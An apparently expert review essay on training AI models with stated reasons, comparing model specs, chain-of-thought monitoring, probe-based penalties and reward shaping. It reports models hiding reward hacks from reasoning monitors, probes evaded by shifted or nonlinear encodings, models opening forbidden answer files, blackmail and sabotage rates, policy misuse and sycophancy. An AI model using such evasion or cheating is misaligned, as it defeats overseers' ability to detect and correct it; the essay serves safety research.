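*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a Spec reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that the values are still rules of action and that the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has if anything widened, even though the new approach sounds closer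 to Anthropic's. The new text warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't act as though they had already changed their mind.

The two companies therefore agree that rules cannot cover everything. They differ more over how far a model should act on its own understanding of the reasons when no rule applies.

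Li and colleagues tested part of this disagreement. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The amounts of training data were equal. Both additions lowered the rate of harmful actions in the email test and in similar ones. They also reduced what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm:

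| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A model might argue, for example, that deleting it is the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Someone who knows why the rule exists can see that this misreads it. The length-matched comparison makes it unlikely that reasons helped merely by adding text, though it covers only five rules and two models from one family.

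Anthropic found a similar effect in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when this served its assigned goal. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted reduced the average rate only from 22% to 15%. Fine-tuning it on transcripts in which the assistant also resisted but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

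The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the difference came from the rest of what it wrote. The second set included better reasons, but the instructions used to generate it also asked for things such as transparency and respect for rules, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect.

The best training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, although these didn't resemble the test at all. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. It was crucial that Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this final step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

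### Citing a principle without being moved by it

A model that has learned its principles can cite them without using them to reach its answer, just as it can write reasoning steps that played no part in the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that training can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons, and says that deliberative alignment helps with this but is not a complete solution.

Several findings support the objection. In policy misuse, a model cites a rule while acting against its purpose. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits from their training documents before reliably showing those traits in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

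Kutasov and colleagues reply that models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. This suggests that better recall may have improved behaviour, but the models were trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

The cheese experiment is a better reply. Li and colleagues changed the reason stated in the documents but kept the fine-tuning data the same, and the model behaved differently in areas the data didn't cover. The stated reason therefore had a causal effect on the model's behaviour. But the experiment changed the model's training, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the value when it makes a choice. Establishing that would need a test on the trained model.

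A principle may also influence a model's behavior without the model citing it. In the email test, models trained on the documents did better than the deliberative alignment baseline even when their fine-tuning examples contained no written reasoning. This helps developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning and would therefore rather not train on it. It also means they can't measure a principle's influence by counting how often the model mentions it.

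These experiments all concern choices that a model can discuss in words, such as whether to blackmail an engineer, and none tests a shortcut in perception. A model could sincerely apply the rule about signs of treatment and still misread an X-ray, because the part of the network that recognises a collapsed lung had learned to respond to the drain.

### Letting a constitution choose what is learned

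McGrath's proposal in the Goodfire essay would apply written principles to that part of the network as well. He imagines a language model with a constitution that would examine what another model is about to learn from every training example. Interpretability tools would split each update into labelled concepts, as they did for the text about maths in pirate speech. The observing model would select which concepts the other model should generalize from and which to discard, and an algorithm would change the update to match. McGrath calls this "giving gradient descent a choice". The constitution would guide the calculation that changes the weights, whereas Constitutional AI uses one to judge answers.

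In the model with two weights, a film of a treated collapse pushes w₁ and w₂ up equally. An observer given the rule about signs of treatment would keep the change to w₁ and discard the change to w₂. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ would go from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, and approach 1, while w₂ stayed at 0. The penalty gives the same solution. The developers would not have to name the drain in advance, because the observer could identify the drain or the clip from its label.

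McGrath admits that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as rewriting the solutions without pirate speech. But his method would need no extra data and could make a different decision for each example. It could also use much more of what an expert says than a single score can convey.

The proposal depends on labels that are accurate and stay accurate. The meaning of a network's components can drift during training, and current tools describe activations mostly as combinations of separate directions, which misses some of their structure. Deleting a direction from the update is not enough in a real network, for the reason McGrath gives in the pirate case, so the proposal needs a more sophisticated algorithm than the one in the two-weight example. The observer would also have to interpret the constitution, and a principle as broad as "do what's best for humanity" would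 leave it much freedom over every update. McGrath reports no experiment with such an observer and says that Goodfire's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

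## Does a constraint on reasoning survive training against it?

Specifying reasons at any level except outcomes requires measuring how a model reaches its answer. A process reward model scores the written steps, a reliance penalty uses a concept direction, and McGrath's observer would read a label on each proposed change. Because training acts on the measurement, a model can learn to satisfy it while still using the forbidden reason. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation" because gradient descent has no intention to hide anything.

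Some researchers consider circumvention so likely, and so hard to notice, that they think developers should never train on a model's reasoning.

### The case for training on outputs alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, made the argument in 2022. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned it into a rule. Let X be a model's output, M the method that produces it, and T a technique for finding out what M is, such as reading the chain of thought or probing the activations. The argument goes like this:

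1. While T plays no part in training, nothing pushes the model to change what T shows. An alarming reading is then good evidence of a bad method.
2. If developers penalise alarming readings, training favours any change that makes them rarer. The model can drop the bad method, or it can keep the method in a form that T doesn't detect.
3. Both changes lower the penalty equally. If the bad method also earns more reward for X, keeping it undetected pays better than dropping it.
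4. Developers then see reassuring readings in either case, so T no longer tells them which change took place.

Yudkowsky writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Mowshowitz concludes that developers should train only on the model's final output and save techniques for analyzing its reasoning for detecting misbehavior. He expects a penalty on the reasoning to look successful at first, because a model learns to stop cheating more easily than it learns to cheat undetectably. With a lot more training, he expects it to learn to cheat undetectably.

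*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells an example by Matt MacDermott of what developers lose when they train against a test. Suppose only 10% of the available training methods produce a model with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of those models and fails 90% of the others. If developers train 100 models without using the test and then discard the ones that fail, 9 good models and 9 bad ones remain, so half are good. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise that share to 90%. If developers instead train against the first test and it is easy to circumvent, all 100 models pass and only 10 are good.

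The example assumes that circumvention is easy, so it illustrates the argument without supporting it. It also shows that discarding models that fail a test weakens the test much less than training against it does. Even if developers keep drawing new models until one passes, the one that passes still has a 50% chance of being good. That changes if they use each failure to decide what to try next, because they are then slowly optimising against the test themselves.

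### What penalties did to written reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested the argument in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could either fix the code or cheat, for instance by making the program exit before the tests could fail. A second language model detected cheating far more accurately when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions.

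The team then added a penalty to the reward for when the monitor flagged cheating in the chain of thought. Early in training, this produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than before. Later, the agent learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked harmless. It cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty, but still fairly often, and the monitor didn't flag the remaining cheats. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of the most advanced models.

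Josh Levy, in a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses, points out that the monitor used in training read the agent's reasoning but not its actions. The team chose this design to study pressure on the reasoning by itself. With this design, the agent only had to keep its intention out of the text. If the monitor had also read the code, solving the problem might have been easier than disguising the cheat in both places. The experiment is strong evidence that a penalty on reasoning alone can fail, but weaker evidence about monitors that read both reasoning and actions.

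Google applied a similar penalty by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

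If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were about 46 silent hacks at the end for every 11 at the start. A developer who tracked only the language of the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved. The penalty made the reasoning less reliable as evidence, but the reasoning still had some value because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

### Leaving the reasoning alone may not protect it

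Mowshowitz's rule assumes that training on X leaves M as it was. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that this is not always so. Its experiments trained models against monitors that saw only the output, and the reasoning text still became less informative, for two reasons:

- A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. The same weights produce both.
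- The answer follows the reasoning, and each word depends on the words before it. If safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, then rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

The paper proposes a remedy for each problem. Compared with ordinary training, the remedies together improved task performance and made the reasoning easier for a monitor to read.

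Other routine choices can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the training included a KL penalty, a common term that keeps a model's text close to what it would have written before training, the models cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This is probably because the original model seldom wrote about cheating, so honest-sounding reasoning received a smaller penalty than an open admission.

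Developers can also put pressure on reasoning without meaning to. If they use a monitor to find loopholes and fix only those, the loopholes that remain will be ones the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. If users can see the reasoning, their ratings will partly reward reasoning that reads well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly trained on chains of thought by accident.

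These findings make the line between outputs and reasoning less sharp than the rule requires. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, applies the same argument to outputs. He objects to training on human judgments of a model's answers because this too rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Nanda also thinks that all training relies on imperfect measures, but concludes that developers have to find out by experiment which ones are safe to use.

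*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who offer a way to predict whether a constraint on written reasoning will survive training against it. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts conflict if developers penalise the reasoning that leads to the best-scoring output. They are aligned if better reasoning increases both, and orthogonal if neither affects the other. In the team's experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor and were also hard to optimise.

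This fits the other results. In Baker and colleagues' tasks, cheating earned reward, so penalizing thoughts about cheating conflicted with the reward for passing tests. Kim and colleagues' chess models had no such conflict, because an accurate analysis of a position never made a good move score worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, offers a simpler rule, that developers may score either steps or outcomes but should not combine the two. The chess results suggest this rule is too strict.

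### Three ways a probe can stop working

A model can change what it writes in its chain of thought while computing the same thing. It is less obvious that a network could change its activations in this way, since the activations are the computation. Fel and colleagues studied what happens to a concept when training penalises it, mostly in the image network that classified birds on matching backgrounds. They found three reasons why a probe for the background could stop working.

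The first is that the concept moves. When the team penalised reliance along a fixed background direction, the network began to represent the background along a different one, where the penalty had no effect. They explain this with a two-layer linear model in which a fixed operation P deletes the concept's direction from the activations and a readout w turns the rest into an answer. Just after the deletion, a new encoding of the concept grows at a rate of about

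‖Pw‖ · β,

where Pw is the part of the readout that the deletion leaves intact, and β is the weight that the best linear predictor would give the concept. The regrowth begins immediately. It follows the direction that the readout already uses for the intended features, and it is faster the more useful the concept is for the task.

Developers can respond by finding the new direction and deleting that too. Suppose the two-weight model has settled at 0.5 for the lung sign and 0.5 for the drain, and developers delete the drain's contribution. A treated collapse now scores only 0.5. If the model can strengthen the lung sign's contribution and rebuild the drain's equally fast, each makes up half the shortfall, so the lung weight rises to 0.75 and the new drain weight is 0.25. Deleting the rebuilt drain contribution leads to weights of 0.875 and 0.125. Each round halves the drain's share because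 the lung sign can replace the drain's contribution. In the bird network, recalculating the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

The second reason is that the network stops representing the concept, in this case the background. The gradient-times-input penalty multiplies the readout's sensitivity to the concept by the amount of the concept present, so it falls to zero if either factor does. The network reduced the second factor, and its activations for land and water backgrounds merged. They stayed separate under a plain gradient penalty, which only measures sensitivity.

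A model can't rely on a concept it no longer represents, so here the constraint has worked, even though the monitor no longer works. Removing the concept matters little for bird backgrounds, but it would matter a lot for a concept such as harmfulness, which a model has to recognise to refuse a harmful request.

Critics worry most about the third possibility, in which the network keeps the concept and can still use it, but no linear probe can detect it. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each X-ray, c and p. The first, c, is 1 if the lung sign is present and −1 if it isn't. The second is p = c × d, where d is 1 if there is a drain and −1 if there isn't. Among films where drains and lung signs occur independently, c and p both average zero, with or without a drain, so no weighted sum of them separates films with a drain from films without one. But c × p equals d, because c² is always 1,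 so a later layer that can multiply recovers d exactly.

Fel and colleagues found a code of roughly this kind after using LEACE, a method that deletes the information a linear probe could use. They applied it at an intermediate layer and kept training the network. At that layer, the original background probe scored an AUC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, both close to guessing, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. By contrast, the original probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 under every reliance penalty applied at the same layer.

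### Five levels of monitoring

When a probe fails, developers need to know which of these things has happened. Fel and colleagues propose checking at five levels, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

| Level | What reads the concept | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The monitor built before training still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still there, perhaps along a new direction |
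| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept is still there, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is available elsewhere in the network |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible from outside, whatever the network represents |

A concept that has moved fails at level 1 and passes at level 2. A product code fails at levels 1 and 2 but passes at level 3, or at level 4 once a later layer has decoded it. A concept that the network has erased from a layer fails at levels 1 to 3.

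The levels also make the word "monitorable" more precise. A company that reports a concept is still readable might mean that its old probe still works, or that its researchers could train a new one if they suspected a problem. Only the first meaning protects a company that keeps using its old probe. Fel and colleagues don't claim that their list of failures is complete. A network might also spread a concept over several layers or words, or combine it with several other features, and each case would probably need its own kind of monitor.

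### How the penalty reaches the activations

The clearest evidence on what breaks a probe comes from Countdown, an arithmetic task in which a language model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Fel and colleagues lowered the reward when an internal score for cheating was high. They varied how that score affected the weights. If ρ is the penalty for an answer τ, and π(τ) is the probability that the model writes it, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

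∇E[ρ] = E[ρ · ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇ρ].

The first part makes heavily penalised answers less likely. The second lowers the penalty for an answer the model has already written, by changing the activations the probe takes as input. Suppose the probe gives a cheating answer a score of 3. With only the first part, training can lower the average score by making that answer rarer. With the second part, it can also change the activations until the same answer scores 0.

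Before training, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. After 150 updates with gradients passing through the probe, its accuracy fell to 0.57. In the versions that used the probe's score only as a reward, its accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so training had changed how the model represented the concept, but a linear probe could still read it. Most of the old probe's loss of accuracy came from passing gradients through it.

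The team measured these accuracies by having the trained versions process text that the model had written before training. This shows that the trained models still represented cheating when they read examples of it, but it is less direct evidence that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating in their own work.

Experiments on harmful answers gave similar results. When gradients passed through the original harmfulness probe, its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new probe scored 0.84 to 0.86. When the team used the same probe only as a reward, its AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. The team also added a penalty with gradients through the probe to a training method that had left the probe mostly intact. This lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in another, which makes it more likely that the gradient was responsible, but these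 runs used only one random seed each. In the sycophancy experiment, where the penalty was on reliance, the original direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

Byrnes had given a theoretical reason to care about this kind of difference. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he defends a design modelled on the brain. He thinks the brain updates beliefs when predictions turn out wrong, but updates desires, which assign a value to beliefs and plans, in response to reward.

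In such a system, an interpretability tool could read the beliefs and help set the reward. The reward would change only the desires, so it would put no direct pressure on the beliefs the tool reads. Byrnes thinks human compassion works like this, because people respond to the mere belief that a distant friend is suffering.

He added a correction in February 2026. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that the tool can't detect, the reward will make that plan more common, though it would not directly create the plan.

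Using a probe's score only as a reward partly achieves this separation, because it removes the most direct way for training to change the activations the probe reads. But a language model uses the same weights for whatever corresponds to beliefs and desires, so the reward still changes those activations indirectly, and Byrnes's correction fully applies. One reader suggested using gradient routing to confine the reward's effects to the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody has shown that a language model has such parameters, or that one can be built to have them without performing worse.

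### When the forbidden reason is also the most useful

Whether a penalty removes a reason or only hides it depends heavily on what else the model could do. Nanda therefore expects constraints to work best when the data allow another good solution, because the constraint then only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn.

Fel and colleagues' formula makes the same prediction, since a concept's regrowth depends on how much the concept could reduce the remaining error. In the example with two weights, the lung sign eventually explains every label, so no error remains for the drain to reduce. A model can likewise predict every bird label without using the background.

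Fel and colleagues gave a small simulated network a task where the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. They deleted the feature's direction, then recalculated and deleted it again at regular intervals. With 20 or more steps between deletions, the network kept rebuilding a linear encoding that a probe could easily read. With 10 steps or fewer, it learned a nonlinear encoding that a linear probe could barely detect. Accuracy immediately after a deletion was still 80%, so the network was using the feature almost as fully as it could.

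Nanda expected that developers could still fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, but he worried that regularly retraining the probe might produce a model that is hard to probe. Recalculating the direction nevertheless helped the bird network, where a good alternative existed. One system used penalties and the other used complete deletion, so comparing them doesn't establish why their results differed. Together with the theory, though, the results suggest that repeatedly updating a probe or direction to track a concept is most dangerous when the concept carries information that nothing else provides.

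Chest drains in real hospitals may be such a concept, so a hospital that penalises a model for relying on them should expect a lower test score on patients like those in its training data. If the score doesn't fall at all, the lungs may contain all the information needed, or the drain may still be affecting the model's output in some other way.

A more accurate detector also makes models more likely to learn the acceptable solution. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by the research organisation FAR, which trained language models on preferences that favoured lies unless a lie detector caught them. In one form of reinforcement learning, models lied over 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also reduced lying.

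### Training time and checks held in reserve

A constraint can work for a while and then fail. Baker and colleagues' penalty helped at first but later did harm. In Fel and colleagues' longest run on harmful answers, with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUC reached 0.30 after 400 updates, which is worse than guessing because the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. The activations had also grown so large that many words passed a cutoff beyond which the penalty no longer applied, so a low penalty no longer indicated harmless text.

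Freezing the model that assigns the score protects the representation behind the score, but training can still produce text that scores well for the wrong reason. In extended runs with a frozen scoring model, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, both of which counted as harmless. Fel and colleagues think nonlinear codes develop more slowly than a change of direction, because the later layers must first learn to read them. An encouraging result after 150 updates may therefore not hold for a much longer run. They say it is an open question whether their mostly favourable results apply to the largest models and training runs.

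For this reason, many people on both sides want to keep some checks out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some measures of good behaviour and reserving others for evaluation. The reserved checks are more useful the less they fail in the same situations as the ones used in training. A second linear probe at the same layer is a fairly weak safeguard, because the change that made the first probe fail may also make the second fail. Editing the drain out of a film and running the model again is a more independent check, since it measures the drain's effect on the output and doesn't depend on how the network represents drains.

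Bronson Schoen, another alignment researcher, thinks internals deserve special protection because they come first in the causal chain. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning text, and those who train on the reasoning text can still check the internals, but those who train on the internals have nothing further back to check. He also expects companies to use any useful method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, though he thinks they should first show that it doesn't. He says OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains on reasoning text, without having shown that this is safe.

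Nanda replies that "internals" covers many different tools. Nonlinear probes may work where linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept may fail without affecting probes for others. The experiments on product codes and refitted probes support him so far. He also questions how much developers would be giving up, since researchers have not yet shown that reading internals helps much with safety beyond detecting misuse. He sees chains of thought differently because they are easy to read and already clearly useful.

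Developers who find a bad reason have gentler options than penalising the model whenever a monitor detects it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe what went wrong, both specifically and in general terms, turning that description into a written principle, and training the model on the principle with constitutional AI or deliberative alignment. The essay's author expects this to cause less hidden misbehaviour than a direct penalty, because it teaches the model a better way to reason instead of only punishing what the monitor caught. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same task.

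## Which level best controls behaviour in new situations?

A constraint can survive training and still fail in cases that the training data didn't cover. The most direct way to compare the levels would be to apply each one to the same task, change the conditions and see what the models do. Few experiments come close to this, and most of those compare ways to stop a language model from picking up an unwanted trait from data that also teach it something useful.

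Bhalla and colleagues compared data filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping, which all aim to remove the same term from one formula. Filtering changes the examples, inoculation prompting uses instructions in ordinary language, and steering and their version of reward shaping use concepts found inside the model.

### Removing one concept's share of the reward

Developers who train a model on a reward usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. If π is the model's policy, π₀ the starting policy and r(x, y) the reward for answer y to prompt x, training tries to maximise

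E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

For each prompt, the objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy can do better than π*. Ideal training therefore only reweights answers the starting model could already give.

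The reward usually mixes several concepts, such as accuracy, helpfulness and tone. If they contribute independently, and cᵢ is the score that a classifier for concept i would give the answer, then

log π* = log π₀ + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ + constant.

An unwanted concept has its own term in this sum, so developers can try to cancel that term and leave the others alone.

Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and the people who rate answers like flattery enough to raise the reward by ln 4, or about 1.4. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the model now flatters half the time. Each method would prevent this in a different way:

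- Data filtering drops the examples in which flattery explains the rating. The remaining examples don't reward flattery, so the rate stays at 20%.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "Flatter the user" during training. If the instruction alone multiplies the odds by four, the model already flatters half the time, and training has little reason to change its weights. Developers then remove the instruction, and the rate returns to 20%.
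- Preventative steering does the same with a flattery vector.
- Reward shaping subtracts a flattery score, s, from the reward, which becomes r − λs. If λs is ln 4 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one, the bonus disappears.

Reward shaping can also reduce flattery, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning it from the data. Doubling λ in this example would reduce the odds of flattery to 1:16, or about 6% of answers.

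To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues added five traits to the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: talking about goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data. They also replaced 5% of the preference data with pairs in which only the preferred answer showed the trait. This was enough to teach the model every trait. In the goblin experiment, half of the answers on one set of test prompts mentioned goblins.

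All four methods reduced the traits substantially. Filtering, which here removed individual tokens, was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness that spread over a whole answer. The test favoured all the methods, because the researchers knew exactly which trait they had added and could generate clean examples of it.

Real traits are harder to separate. When the team tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as tables and emoji usually became rarer too. We would expect this if the habits share much of their representation, which would violate the formula's assumption of independence. Scores from sparse autoencoders were more selective but had a weaker effect on the targeted habit.

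The methods also differed when the problem came from an existing dataset. Training on Dolci, a public collection of preference data, made models refuse fewer harmful requests. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping restored these refusals fairly consistently without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the team left it out of the reported results. Of four narrower problems, such as agreeing with users' speculative physics, even the best method produced a statistically reliable reduction in only one, inventing web links.

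### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

Filtering depends on finding the examples that teach the trait. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where this seems impossible. They studied OLMo 3, an open language model trained partly with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

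The test began with 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly. The user then objected without evidence, for instance with "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate was the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections. It rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

Nothing in the preference data appeared to train the model to give way to users. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained more than one exchange. The user corrected a fact in 11 pairs, and the model did not wrongly back down in any of them. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

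Blank and colleagues traced the problem to the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in the same test. The reward that best explains such labels is

ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models would write answer y. Training therefore rewards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including tendencies that barely show in any single answer.

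The team checked this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Training on the large and small Qwen models' answers alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the team swapped the labels to mark the small model's answers as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

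Filtering hardly helped. The team ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in activations between each pair's two answers matched the change DPO had made to the model. Earlier researchers had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by dropping the top 30,000 pairs on such a ranking. Here, dropping 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy.

Fel and colleagues studied the same problem in DPO training data. A language model judged less than 1% of the data to be sycophantic, and more of those answers were rejected than preferred. The researchers wanted a model as capable as the one after DPO and no more sycophantic than the one before it. Lowering the learning rate can't achieve this, because it reduces the gains in capability along with the increase in sycophancy. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting gave roughly the same trade-off as a lower learning rate.

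Fel and colleagues came close to the goal with a gradient-times-input penalty on the preference margin, which is how strongly the model favours one answer in a pair over the other. The trained model kept its capability gains on six benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed at the original level. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, at strengths of the same order of magnitude. Preventative steering did moderately well. But several other reliance penalties failed, so acting on an internal concept isn't enough by itself.

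Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need some examples that visibly contain the trait, because otherwise they have nothing to cancel. Gradient times input changes the direction of each update, so it can block a change that builds up slightly with each of thousands of ordinary-looking examples. They did not test this explanation directly.

The result is good evidence that filtering individual examples can fail where an internal constraint works. But developers can also change who writes the data, so the result doesn't show that they have to work inside the model. Blank and colleagues found that training on pairs chosen by a judge from the answers of 23 models produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. They recommend using writers with similar levels of sycophancy. Fel and colleagues changed the preference data only by filtering it, so they didn't compare their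 penalty with this remedy.

The sycophancy rate also counts only correct answers that become wrong, so a model that rejected every correction, even valid ones, would get a perfect score. Developers would need a separate test to check whether the model had learned when to change its answer, as they would for the models that learned to ignore all hints after consistency training.

### From Countdown to chess

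The Countdown experiment is a more direct test of behaviour in a new situation. Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The prompt stated only a range that contained the target, while the forbidden file gave the exact number.

A correct expression on attempt n earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a correct first attempt earned 1 and a correct second attempt 0.9. A model that never succeeded earned nothing. The model could get the full reward by opening the file or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Even the second, honest route depends on a pattern that might not hold elsewhere, though nobody had forbidden using it.

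Ordinary training taught the model to cheat. The share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

The team took the highest internal cheating score at any token in each attempt and compared it with the average for a group of 32 attempts. They subtracted up to 0.4 from the reward for each standard deviation above the average, and added to the reward at the same rate for attempts below it. Every version that used a meaningful score nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates and ended with 96% to 98% honest solutions. A score based on a random direction had no such effect.

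Before calculating the update, the team also tried removing the attempts that opened the file. This stopped the cheating in only one of three runs. Training neither rewards nor penalizes a removed attempt, so it doesn't directly discourage opening the file.

They then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with another forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess in this experiment.

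| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on Countdown | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary training | 99% | 1% |
| After shaping with the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| After shaping with a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

Both cheating and honesty carried over to a subject the training hadn't covered. Honest solving also improved more than we would expect if the model had only stopped opening the file. Before training, it honestly solved 37% of the puzzles on which it left the file closed (26 of every 70). Training on Countdown may also have improved how it works through a task with tools.

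In the chess test, as in Countdown, the answer is in a file that the model must not open, so it provides less evidence about other kinds of cheating, such as rewriting a program's tests. One version of the score provides some evidence about those. The team found its direction from honest and cheating solutions to software tasks, and that version still identified the cheating in Countdown well enough to suppress it.

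### How much the comparisons can settle

Opening a file is a visible action, so the internal score may not have been necessary. A simple program could have detected it and subtracted a fixed penalty, or a process reward model could have marked the step as wrong. Fel and colleagues compared their scores with ordinary training, a random direction and the removal of cheating attempts, but not with either of these alternatives. The experiment shows that an internal score can control how cheating generalizes, but not whether supervising the steps would have worked equally well.

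These comparisons don't show how all the levels rank, because none includes a model trained with process supervision or on written principles about the unwanted behaviour. They also come largely from Goodfire, which has probably had more practice tuning its own internal methods than the alternatives. The models trained in the sycophancy and Countdown experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the Countdown results are averages of three runs. Blank and colleagues' independent study adds evidence for the sycophancy problem but didn't test Goodfire's solution.

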